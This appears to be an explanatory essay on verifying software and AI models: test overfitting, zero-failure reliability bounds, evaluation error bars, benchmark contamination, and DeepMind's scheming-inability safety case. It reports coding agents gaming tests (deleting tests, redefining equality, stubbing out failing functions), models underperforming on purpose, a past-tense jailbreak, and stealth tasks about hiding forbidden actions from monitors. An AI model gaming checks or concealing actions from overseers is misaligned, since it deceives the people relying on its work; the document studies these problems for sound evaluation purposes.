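But the program charges 15 euros for an ordinary 12 kg parcel, which should cost 5. The tests execute every statement and branch, so the coverage report looks as good as before. This kind of code, which programmers call special-casing, is obvious in a five-line function but much less so in a million lines.

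Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, explain that the agent stops as soon as it has any program that passes the visible tests, and that far more programs pass those tests than meet the specification. A wrong program can also pass by chance. If each wrong program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a suite, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 independent wrong attempts passes.

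Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured deliberate shortcuts in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests of programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. The shortcuts included deleting tests and redefining the comparison operator so that a wrong answer counted as equal to the right one. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and the tasks were designed to elicit cheating, so the figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

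Bun's agents did something similar on a small scale. When Sumner asked them to make all the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds, and the behavior stopped within a few hours.

The SpecBench benchmark gives agents one set of tests and hides a second set that uses several features together. According to Sion and April's summary of the results, leading agents pass nearly all the visible tests but still fail hidden ones. Some of their programs lacked features, and some had memorized the inputs in the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program, which is a particular concern for programs of a million lines.

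The tests themselves may also be poor. SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which models repair real bugs in Python projects, and a repair counts as successful if it passes the chosen tests. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI asked 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, and they flagged 61 percent for tests that might reject a correct repair. For *UTBoost* (2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote additional tests to catch the opposite mistake, and found 345 wrong repairs that had counted as successes.

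Speed measurements can have the same weakness. Malis advertises pgrust's new query engine as up to three times faster than ClickHouse, a rival database whose developers run a speed comparison called ClickBench. In October 2026, alexey-milovidov's *Remove pgrust* proposed deleting pgrust from ClickBench, alleging that its results came from code written specifically for the benchmark's 43 queries. The accusation comes from a competitor's project, but an auditor could check it independently by changing the queries slightly and measuring whether pgrust is still as fast.

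How a program was developed affects what its test score means. The c2rust tool translated PostgreSQL without using the tests, so the translation's score of 100 percent is good evidence that it is faithful. The first version of pgrust reached 96 percent largely because agents worked through the failing test files, which makes its score weaker evidence. For the same reason, the final scores in Wang and Sengupta's project probably overstate how well the Python version matches the original. It solved 34 of the 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 38 for the original, but Wang and Sengupta had used that benchmark to decide what to repair. Similar totals also don't show that the two agents solved the same tasks.

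### Tests that the builder has not seen

The most direct remedy is to hold back some tests until the program is finished. If the program passes 99 percent of the visible tests but only 80 percent of equally difficult hidden ones, the developers or their agents have probably fitted it to the visible tests. The hidden tests should combine features in new ways, because the program may pass small variations on the visible tests for the same wrong reasons.

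Hidden tests lose value with use, because developers who learn that one has failed can fix that case without fixing the underlying fault. Sion and April recommend giving the developers only an example of the failure, not the test itself. The developers still learn something in each round, so it makes sense to keep a final set of tests that nobody runs until the end.

It also helps if somebody else writes the tests. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from written specifications and write its own tests. They then inserted 46 faults into correct versions of the services and compared these tests with those of other models. This is the share of the faults that each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs:

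| Author of the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The model that built the service | 85.1% |
| The same model in a new session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

The model in the new session first wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. One service processed payments, and a repeated request was not supposed to charge a user twice, even if the user had logged in again in between. The builder had programmed this correctly but never tested it. The builder's tests missed both faults of this type in all ten trials, while the new session's tests detected them in six.

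GPT-5.5, a different company's model, did not do better than the builder, but this compares only two models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task. The study also did not test whether auditors can catch wrong programs that pass their own tests, because every service the builder wrote was correct. It covered only three small services, which are very different from a million-line program. The result does suggest that an auditor can get better tests with little effort by starting a new session that does not include the builder's reasoning.

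Writing tests from the specification also helped reveal what it left open. In 91 percent of the runs, the model reported at least one open question, such as whether two names count as the same if they differ only in the case of a non-English letter. None of the questions that Sion and April had planted came up in the builder's tests, and if nobody asks such questions, the builder decides the answers without telling anyone.

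### Making sure that the tests ran

A test suite can pass because tests that would have failed were skipped. Before merging the new version of Bun, Sumner checked by hand that the suite was running and not skipping tests. An auditor can check for skipped tests by comparing the number of tests in the source files with the number in the test report for each platform.

Tests can also fail a correct program, as happened to Sion and April. Their software called every test without supplying its inputs, so tests that needed inputs failed on every program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that they had at first considered invalid. Had they used the unfiltered results to decide on a release, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. A builder model had pointed out the cause when it refused to change its code in response to these failures. After they corrected the mistake,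 they would still have blocked a correct program in 8 cases, mostly because some of the remaining tests demanded behavior that the specification did not require.

Before trusting a test suite, an auditor can check it with a very small mutation test. The auditor runs the suite on a version of the program that everyone accepts as correct, and then on copies that each have an obvious fault in a different major component. A program with 50 major components needs only 51 runs. The results show whether each component's tests are running and whether their failures reach the report, but they don't measure how good the tests are.

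## Turning a record of passed tests into a failure rate

Once an auditor has confirmed that the tests ran, a client may ask how often the program will fail in use. If no test failed, a short formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. But the formula applies only if the tests sample the operational profile, and few test suites do.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a program fails on a randomly chosen use with probability p. It then gets through n independent uses without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 percent, a clean record of 1,000 tests would be a coincidence of about 1 in 23,000, so the auditor can safely reject that value. If p were 0.1 percent, the same record would turn up 37 percent of the time, so the auditor can't reject it. By convention, auditors reject every value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The limit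 is therefore where

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 95 percent confidence, p is below this limit:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
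| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These figures are upper limits on the failure rate, not estimates of it, so a program that has passed all 1,000 tests may never fail. If one of the 1,000 tests fails, the limit rises from 0.3 to about 0.47 percent.

The formula rests on several assumptions. This is what 1,000 clean tests are worth if one of them is false:

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
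| The inputs are a random sample from the operational profile | The formula gives no limit for real use |
| The tests are independent | 100 questions in ten near-identical wordings each may be worth only 100 tests, which allows 3% |
| p stays the same | A program that leaks memory may pass 1,000 tests from a fresh start and crash after a week |
| The oracle notices every failure | If it notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6% |
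| Nobody chose this record because it was clean | If 20 versions each fail 0.3% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 1,000 tests |

The system doesn't have to give the same output every time. A language model may answer the same prompt well one time and badly another, and p includes that variation.

### Why an ordinary test suite doesn't qualify

The formula can't give a meaningful failure rate for Bun's Rust version from the 60,624 tests it passed on Linux, because nobody drew those tests at random from what Bun's users do. Developers usually write tests for particular features and past bugs. The formula would put the rate below 1 in 20,000 uses. Running the suite every night for 100 nights would raise the number of passed tests to about six million without adding any new inputs.

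The error can be large. Suppose 2 percent of all videos come from one model of camera, and a decoder fails on all of those videos and no others. If testers pick 1,000 files by hand and none comes from that camera, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, though the true rate is 2 percent. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 such files. A test suite can also overstate the failure rate, for instance if half of its files are deliberately damaged.

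Testers often divide the possible inputs into classes and try one or a few from each, which is called partition testing. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compared this with purely random testing in simulations. In variations on an earlier model of the two methods, random tests were always at least 80 percent as likely to find a failure as the same number of partition tests. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when some classes failed much more often than the rest, so it helps most when the tester already suspects where the faults are.

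Testing by class gives even weaker support for a claim about failure rate. By their calculation, passing one test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. For 99 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses, it would have to handle about 4.6 million randomly sampled inputs without a failure.

Hamlet and Taylor still recommend partition testing for finding faults, and consider it the only way to look for rare catastrophic ones. For example, a partition with a separate class for the largest slice number would have exposed the FFmpeg fault.

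### Repairs restart the count

If a program passes 900 tests, fails one and then passes another 1,000 after a repair, the developers can't claim 1,900 clean tests, because the first 900 were tests of a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. To gain confidence in a repair from running the program, testers have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

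The same is true of any new version. FFmpeg's vulnerability dates from a refactoring in 2010, so even a perfect record from before then would have given an auditor no evidence about it. Old tests can count towards a new version only if there is a separate argument that the change doesn't affect the uses they sampled. That argument claims the two versions are equivalent for those uses, even though a repair deliberately changes the program.

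### A billion hours without a failure

A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour of operation. It officially excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the figure comes from a risk analysis, it has to cover failures of every kind. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because it would still allow about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

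The probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate per hour. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. For a rate of 10^-9 per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate that a program with a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. That target is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour, and the result is an average wait, not a 95 percent limit. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

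They then considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from the failures found and repaired so far. They fitted a trend to data from each of six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Even if the trends continued perfectly, finding just the last bug before the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are increasingly rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

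Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10^12 executions. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. If such joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

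Computers have become much cheaper since then. A million machines could simulate 3 billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their paper after 20 years. They agree that much longer tests are now feasible, but say that doubts about the simulation and the oracle then matter more. Tests on a simulator that never produces a certain sensor fault will record no failures from that fault, however long they run.

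Some systems also have targets that are much easier to test. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant acts only when something else has gone wrong, so testers can count demands, the occasions when it has to act, instead of hours. British guidelines from the early 1990s assumed that safety-critical software fails on at least one demand in 10,000, however good it seems, and relied on separate protection systems for any further reliability. About 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure are enough to support a claim that the software fails no more often than that.

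### Adding what is known about the design

An auditor usually has some evidence about a program before testing it. The developers may have a good record, the program may be simple, and a proof may cover part of it. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results.

Suppose an auditor has studied a small program and considers it 50 percent likely to have no fault, but expects it to fail once in 1,000 uses if it does have one. A faulty program would pass 3,000 tests only about 5 percent of the time, so a clean record raises the probability that there is no fault from 50 to 95 percent. This is a much stronger result than the 0.1 percent limit from the formula, because a program without faults won't fail even in a billion uses. But if a fault would cause a failure only once in a million uses, the same 3,000 tests leave the probability at practically 50 percent.

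So for rare failures, nearly all the confidence has to come from the other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it is usually strong enough. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and the auditor knows nothing else about it, the expected chance of success in the eleventh is 11/12, or 92 percent. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but doesn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

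After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer with no prior evidence would calculate only a 50 percent chance of another 1,000 hours without one. The chance of another billion would be about one in a million.

Others have since cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They also called for more attention to the probability that a program has no faults, as in the example above. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that putting a figure on reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

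*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but also says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The aviation standard DO-178B set no numerical failure rate for software because the available methods were not considered trustworthy. It relies instead on good practice, including the MC/DC requirement.

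### Estimating what a fuzzer hasn't seen yet

A fuzzer can run a billion inputs, but they come from its own generator, not from users. Those runs can still be used to estimate how much new behavior the generator would produce if it kept going. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who use the species they have seen only once to estimate how many they have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the underlying estimate while working on German naval codes (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, in The Fuzzing Book).

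Suppose a fuzzer runs 1,000 random inputs, none of which crashes the program, and records the path each one takes:

| Path | Inputs |
|---|---|
| A | 700 |
| B | 250 |
| C | 43 |
| D | 2 |
| E, F, G, H and I | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. Here it is 5/1,000, so the next input has about a 0.5 percent chance of taking a new path. This is because five of the 1,000 inputs each took a path that none of the other 999 took, and further inputs should take new paths about as often.

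Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a vulnerability when none has appeared so far. For crashes alone, the zero-failure formula gives a smaller upper limit here, 0.3 percent. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing, since it shows how much new behavior is still appearing.

Researchers have since corrected the estimate in both directions. A fuzzer that uses coverage to guide its search becomes more likely to find a particular fault over time. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the estimate substantially understates the risk for such fuzzers, although Böhme's first experiments had suggested that it worked reasonably well for them. An engineer who relied on it might end a campaign that would have to be orders of magnitude longer to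 reach the permitted risk.

The estimate can also be far too high if testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input may execute a thousand new pieces at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program. The number of pieces executed exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that execute at least one such piece. Three of the hundred inputs do, so the estimate is 3 percent.

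In one test on FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, 425 pieces of code had each run exactly once after 24 hours, across 59 different inputs. The method therefore predicted that about 59 inputs in the next batch of the same size would reach new code, and 58 did. It was less accurate for the image library libpng, where after six hours it predicted nine such inputs and there was one.

Even an accurate estimate applies only to the inputs the fuzzer generates. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the estimate as the risk from an attacker with a similar or weaker fuzzer and similar or smaller resources. A very low estimate would be correct for FFmpeg's fault, but somebody who read the code could still build a file that triggers it.

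### Whose inputs count

None of these limits depends on what is inside the system. A thousand random samples without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, whether the outputs come from source code or from a network's weights. Whether anyone knows the operational profile, and whether it stays the same, matters much more.

Flight-control software gets readings from known sensors within known ranges, and engineers can record real flights. A chatbot gets whatever people type, which changes as they discover new uses, hold longer conversations or connect it to other software, so before release the developer has to guess what the inputs will be. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that even for a model meant for internal use at Google, the developer didn't fully specify which teams would use it or for what.

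But some networks have narrow, stable jobs, such as reading postcodes on envelopes, while some programs, such as web browsers and video decoders, have to handle files from anyone in the world. Access to the source code doesn't make the operational profile of these programs any easier to predict.

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can sample real prompts if privacy rules allow it. The model can easily answer three million of them, but somebody has to judge whether each answer is acceptable. At a minute per answer, that is 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 years for one person working full time. The result would apply only to one version of the model and to the period from which the prompts came.

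## Evaluating a neural network by its behavior

Developers and auditors usually test a language model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts that they write or collect, because judging millions of real conversations would take too long. The conclusions they can draw from the score depend on how they chose the prompts, ran the model and graded its answers.

### How to run an evaluation

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its chatbot gives customers correct information about refunds. An evaluation could go like this:

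1. Define the behavior. "Correct" may mean that an answer contains nothing false, or that it also mentions every exception that applies. The same answers would score lower by the second definition.
2. Collect the tasks. If the evaluators draw past customer questions at random, the score can support a rate claim. If they write the questions themselves, they can include rare cases, such as a gift that arrived broken, but the score then applies only to questions like theirs.
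3. If the claim is that the model can't do something, draw out its full ability with better instructions, tools or extra training. If the claim is about ordinary use, test exactly the setup that customers get.
4. Run each task several times, because the answers can vary.
5. Grade the answers, using fixed rules, another AI model or people.
6. Report the score with its uncertainty, the number of tasks, and which tasks resemble each other.

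The answer format is part of the definition of what an evaluation measures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) use multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer using shortcuts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can depend on whether it picks from given answers or writes its own.

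A low score may only reflect a poor evaluation setup. Wang and Sengupta's Python agent, for example, solved more tasks after repairs to the software around the language model. Some models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments. So success at a task is stronger evidence that a model can do it than failure is that it can't.

Repeated runs can support several different claims. If a model answers a question correctly 90 percent of the time and the evaluators ask it ten times, they can expect these results:

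| What they count | Result | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The average share of right answers | 90% | How often a customer gets the right answer |
| At least one right answer in ten | Nearly 100% | Whether the model is able to answer |
| Ten right answers in ten | 35% | Whether a customer can rely on it |

For dangerous requests, a single bad answer matters most. If a model gives out a poison recipe one time in ten, asking once will miss it 90 percent of the time, while asking ten times will reveal it 65 percent of the time.

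### Why 1,000 prompts can be worth 120

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger imaginary supply of similar questions. The standard error (SE) measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. If the shop's chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 independent questions correctly, then

```
SE = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) = 0.0095
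95% confidence interval = 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.0095 = 88.1% to 91.9%
```

Now suppose that the evaluators wrote only 20 templates, such as "I bought a [product] [number] days ago. Can I return it?", and filled in each of them in 50 ways. A chatbot that misunderstands a template will probably fail many of its versions. The results might look like this:

| Number of templates | Right answers per template | Right answers in total |
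|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 of 50 | 500 |
| 5 | 45 of 50 | 225 |
| 5 | 35 of 50 | 175 |

The score is still 90 percent, but the questions are no longer independent. Miller gives this formula for questions that come in groups, or clusters:

```
SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )
```

Here n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score of question i in cluster c (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and s̄ is the average score. The sums run over all pairs of different questions from the same template. A pair increases the standard error if the chatbot got both questions right or both wrong, and reduces it if the chatbot got only one right. If the answers within a template are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error.

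In the example, SE² is 0.00009 and the pairs add 0.00066, so the clustered standard error is the square root of 0.00075, or 0.027. The interval runs from 84.6 to 95.4 percent, which is nearly three times as wide as before. About 120 independent questions would have given the same precision. Writing more templates would narrow the interval, but filling in each template in 500 ways instead of 50 would hardly change it.

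In the extreme case, the chatbot gets every version of 18 templates right and every version of the other two wrong. The 1,000 questions then provide exactly as much information as 20 independent questions, and the formula gives an interval of 77 to 103 percent. The upper end exceeds 100 percent because the formula relies on an approximation that works only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, so with 20 templates even the interval of 84.6 to 95.4 percent is only a rough guide.

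The effect is just as large in real evaluations. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analyzed results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. For MGSM, which asks each of 250 math problems in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. Many evaluators still publish scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026).

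Repeated runs of one question also form a cluster, so Miller recommends averaging them before calculating the standard error. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Running each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

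### Rewording the question

A confidence interval accounts only for the random selection of questions, so it doesn't include how much a model's answers change when the same question is worded differently.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models, using settings that removed randomness from the answers. Overall accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for some models and benchmarks, the answers to up to 23 percent of the questions switched between right and wrong. For example, if rewording 100 questions makes 12 right answers wrong and 11 wrong answers right, the score falls by only one point even though 23 results changed.

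Most of the models were older, and some of the switches may come from faulty rewordings. A language model wrote the rewordings, and the people who checked a sample agreed with the automated filter on only 92 to 98 percent of the pairs.

Newer models have the same weakness, at least for typing mistakes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests models with changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points. These figures are for the worst change of each type, so they overstate the effect of an average typo. Still, a single type of change altered the ranking of the models in 63 percent of cases.

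Checks like these are a form of metamorphic testing and are particularly useful for testing refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got around a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Evaluators who tried only the present tense would have recorded a refusal.

### Test questions in the training data

A language model may also have been trained on the test, because developers use huge collections of text that can include published benchmarks and their answers. This resembles the parcel program that special-cased its test parcels, but a network has no line of code where evaluators could find the special case, so they have to look for signs of it in the network's output.

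*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers gave base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model continue writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the benchmark's next questions and answers in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". Its continuations revealed 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

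When the researchers counted every leaked task as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6 percent, and it dropped from first to last of four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only 1.5 points. This correction is deliberately harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked tasks anyway. But the method counts only word-for-word copies, so it would miss a model that learned from the test questions without memorizing them.

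Keeping the tests hidden doesn't always help. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, but the instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers prompted the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. These counts are approximate because an automated judge made them.

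Evaluators can change familiar tasks and see whether the score drops. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The changes may also have made the tasks harder, which could explain some of the drop.

### Graders that make mistakes

Flawed grading and leaked tests can mask each other's effects on a score. SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 programming problems that OpenAI kept after its 2024 review of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of these problems that an earlier model had often failed. Of the 138, 59.4 percent still had serious flaws in the tests or the description, which is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set.

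In one benchmark problem, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify, so a programmer who followed the description could easily fail. GPT-5.2 had learned in training that the software added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it solved the problem. OpenAI no longer reports scores on this benchmark.

Fixed tests can't grade a conversation or an essay, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) summarizes research in which such judges favored longer answers or answers in a certain position, and tended to be lenient. But when three AI judges followed a detailed scoring guide for *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark on responding to computer break-ins, their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with a human security expert's. Good agreement on one subject doesn't guarantee it on another.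 *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found no consistent pattern in where judges disagree about safety.

Small grading errors matter most when the behavior is rare. Suppose a judge recognizes 90 percent of harmful answers but also flags 2 percent of harmless ones:

| In 10,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 (1%) | 50 (0.5%) |
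| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 90 | 45 |
| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 198 | 199 |
| Reported rate of harmful answers | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Model B is twice as safe, but the reported rates are almost the same, and most of the flagged answers are harmless. More prompts would make these figures more precise but wouldn't correct the grading errors. An auditor should have people regrade a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged answers, and use the number of errors they find to correct the rate.

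### From the test to real use

Even when the questions are new and graded perfectly, a score may not predict how a model behaves after release. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a collection of more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

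Questions that resembled those conversations might have exposed the problem, but somebody would have had to think of them. Red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to make a model misbehave, helps because the testers can adapt to what they see. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failure to find one may depend on who the testers were, how long they tried and which tools they had. After release, evaluators can check their predictions against a sample of real conversations.

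### DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme

The most ambitious use of evaluations is to argue that a model can't do serious damage. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend.

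DeepMind didn't try to prove that Gemini had no such goals. Its argument was that the model lacked the ability to act on them:

1. To cause severe harm when DeepMind uses it internally, a scheming model would need two things: the stealth of a highly skilled person, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
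3. It therefore could not cause severe harm even if it had harmful goals.

This approach has three advantages. Abilities are easier to test than intentions. The argument also doesn't need a sample of realistic prompts, because a model that can't hide its actions in a simple test is unlikely to hide them from experienced engineers. And if the evidence about one ability turns out to be wrong, the evidence about the other could still support the conclusion. DeepMind reasoned that normal oversight has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill at stealth.

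For the second step, DeepMind used five stealth evaluations and 11 evaluations of situational awareness. In one stealth task, the model had to remove traces of a forbidden action. In another, it had to word prohibited content so that an automated monitor wouldn't notice it. Gemini did poorly on both. In most of the awareness tasks, the model had to notice and remove a restriction in its environment to succeed, and the models didn't do this reliably.

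Six outside reviewers with experience in safety engineering and AI spent about four person-months on the case and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that in 9 of the 11 awareness tests, the model had to realize essentially the same thing, that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. By their count, the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones, which is the same problem as with the shop's 20 templates.

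A model could also fail these tests for other reasons. It might understand its situation but be bad at using the tools, or it might understand and choose not to act. Nearly all the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss knowledge that a model with a memory gathers over weeks. The reviewers rated how well the results supported each claim:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Gemini does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
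| Gemini lacks the stealth of a highly skilled person | Weak |
| Current models fail the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

They also disputed the first step, that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Both were accidents in which nobody was hiding anything, so they don't refute a claim about scheming, but DeepMind's headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned" is broader. They also show that one ordinary-looking change can get past normal oversight, which might be all a scheming model needs.

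The reviewers' most general objection is that black-box tests could never be enough. Developers of systems that can cause severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around 10^-9, and no known method can do this with black-box testing alone. The formula for tests without a failure leads to the same conclusion, for ordinary programs as well as networks. This is a good reason not to rely on evaluations alone, but it is less clearly an objection to DeepMind's reasoning, which concerns what the model can do rather than how often it fails. That reasoning depends on whether a model that fails the tests would also fail in practice, so the narrow range of tests is a bigger problem for it.

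DeepMind had named many of the weak points itself. Its tests might be too hard or too specific, the human results used for comparison were few and noisy, better software around the model could raise its abilities, and a model might underperform on purpose. DeepMind expected the case to hold only for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument openly and releasing the evaluations, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to deploy a model or meant it as research, but they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision.

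### Whether tests can show that a hidden goal is absent

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu extended this kind of criticism to laws and official guidelines. They examined 21, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. By their reading, many call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while outside evaluators can usually examine only a model's behavior. A developer may still be able to comply by filing documents, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that nobody else can then check whether the developer's claim is true.

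Their central argument is that a model which hides a goal during the evaluation produces the same record as a model without the goal. Bayes' rule shows what follows:

```
odds of a hidden goal after the tests
  = odds before × P(clean record | hidden goal) / P(clean record | no hidden goal)
```

If the model hides its goal perfectly, both probabilities are the same, the fraction is 1, and even a million clean tests do not change the odds. If it slips on 1 percent of prompts and the graders notice every slip, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent prompts, so a clean record cuts the odds to about a twentieth of what they were. The argument is therefore decisive only for a model that recognizes tests and almost never fails to conceal its goal. How well models can do that has to be determined by experiment.

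Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioral evaluations sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, and for bounding how biased it is or how sensitive it is to specified changes in its input. To check for hidden goals and deception, they want outside evaluators to examine the model's internals as well, though they think the methods for this are not yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence on their own.

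### What evaluations do well

An evaluation can test the whole system that people use. A shop's chatbot consists of a network, the shop's instructions, filters and perhaps access to the order database. Evaluators who type questions into the same window as customers test all of these together. Someone who studies only the network may miss a fault in the filters, just as tests of Bun's debug build could miss a fault that existed only in the release build.

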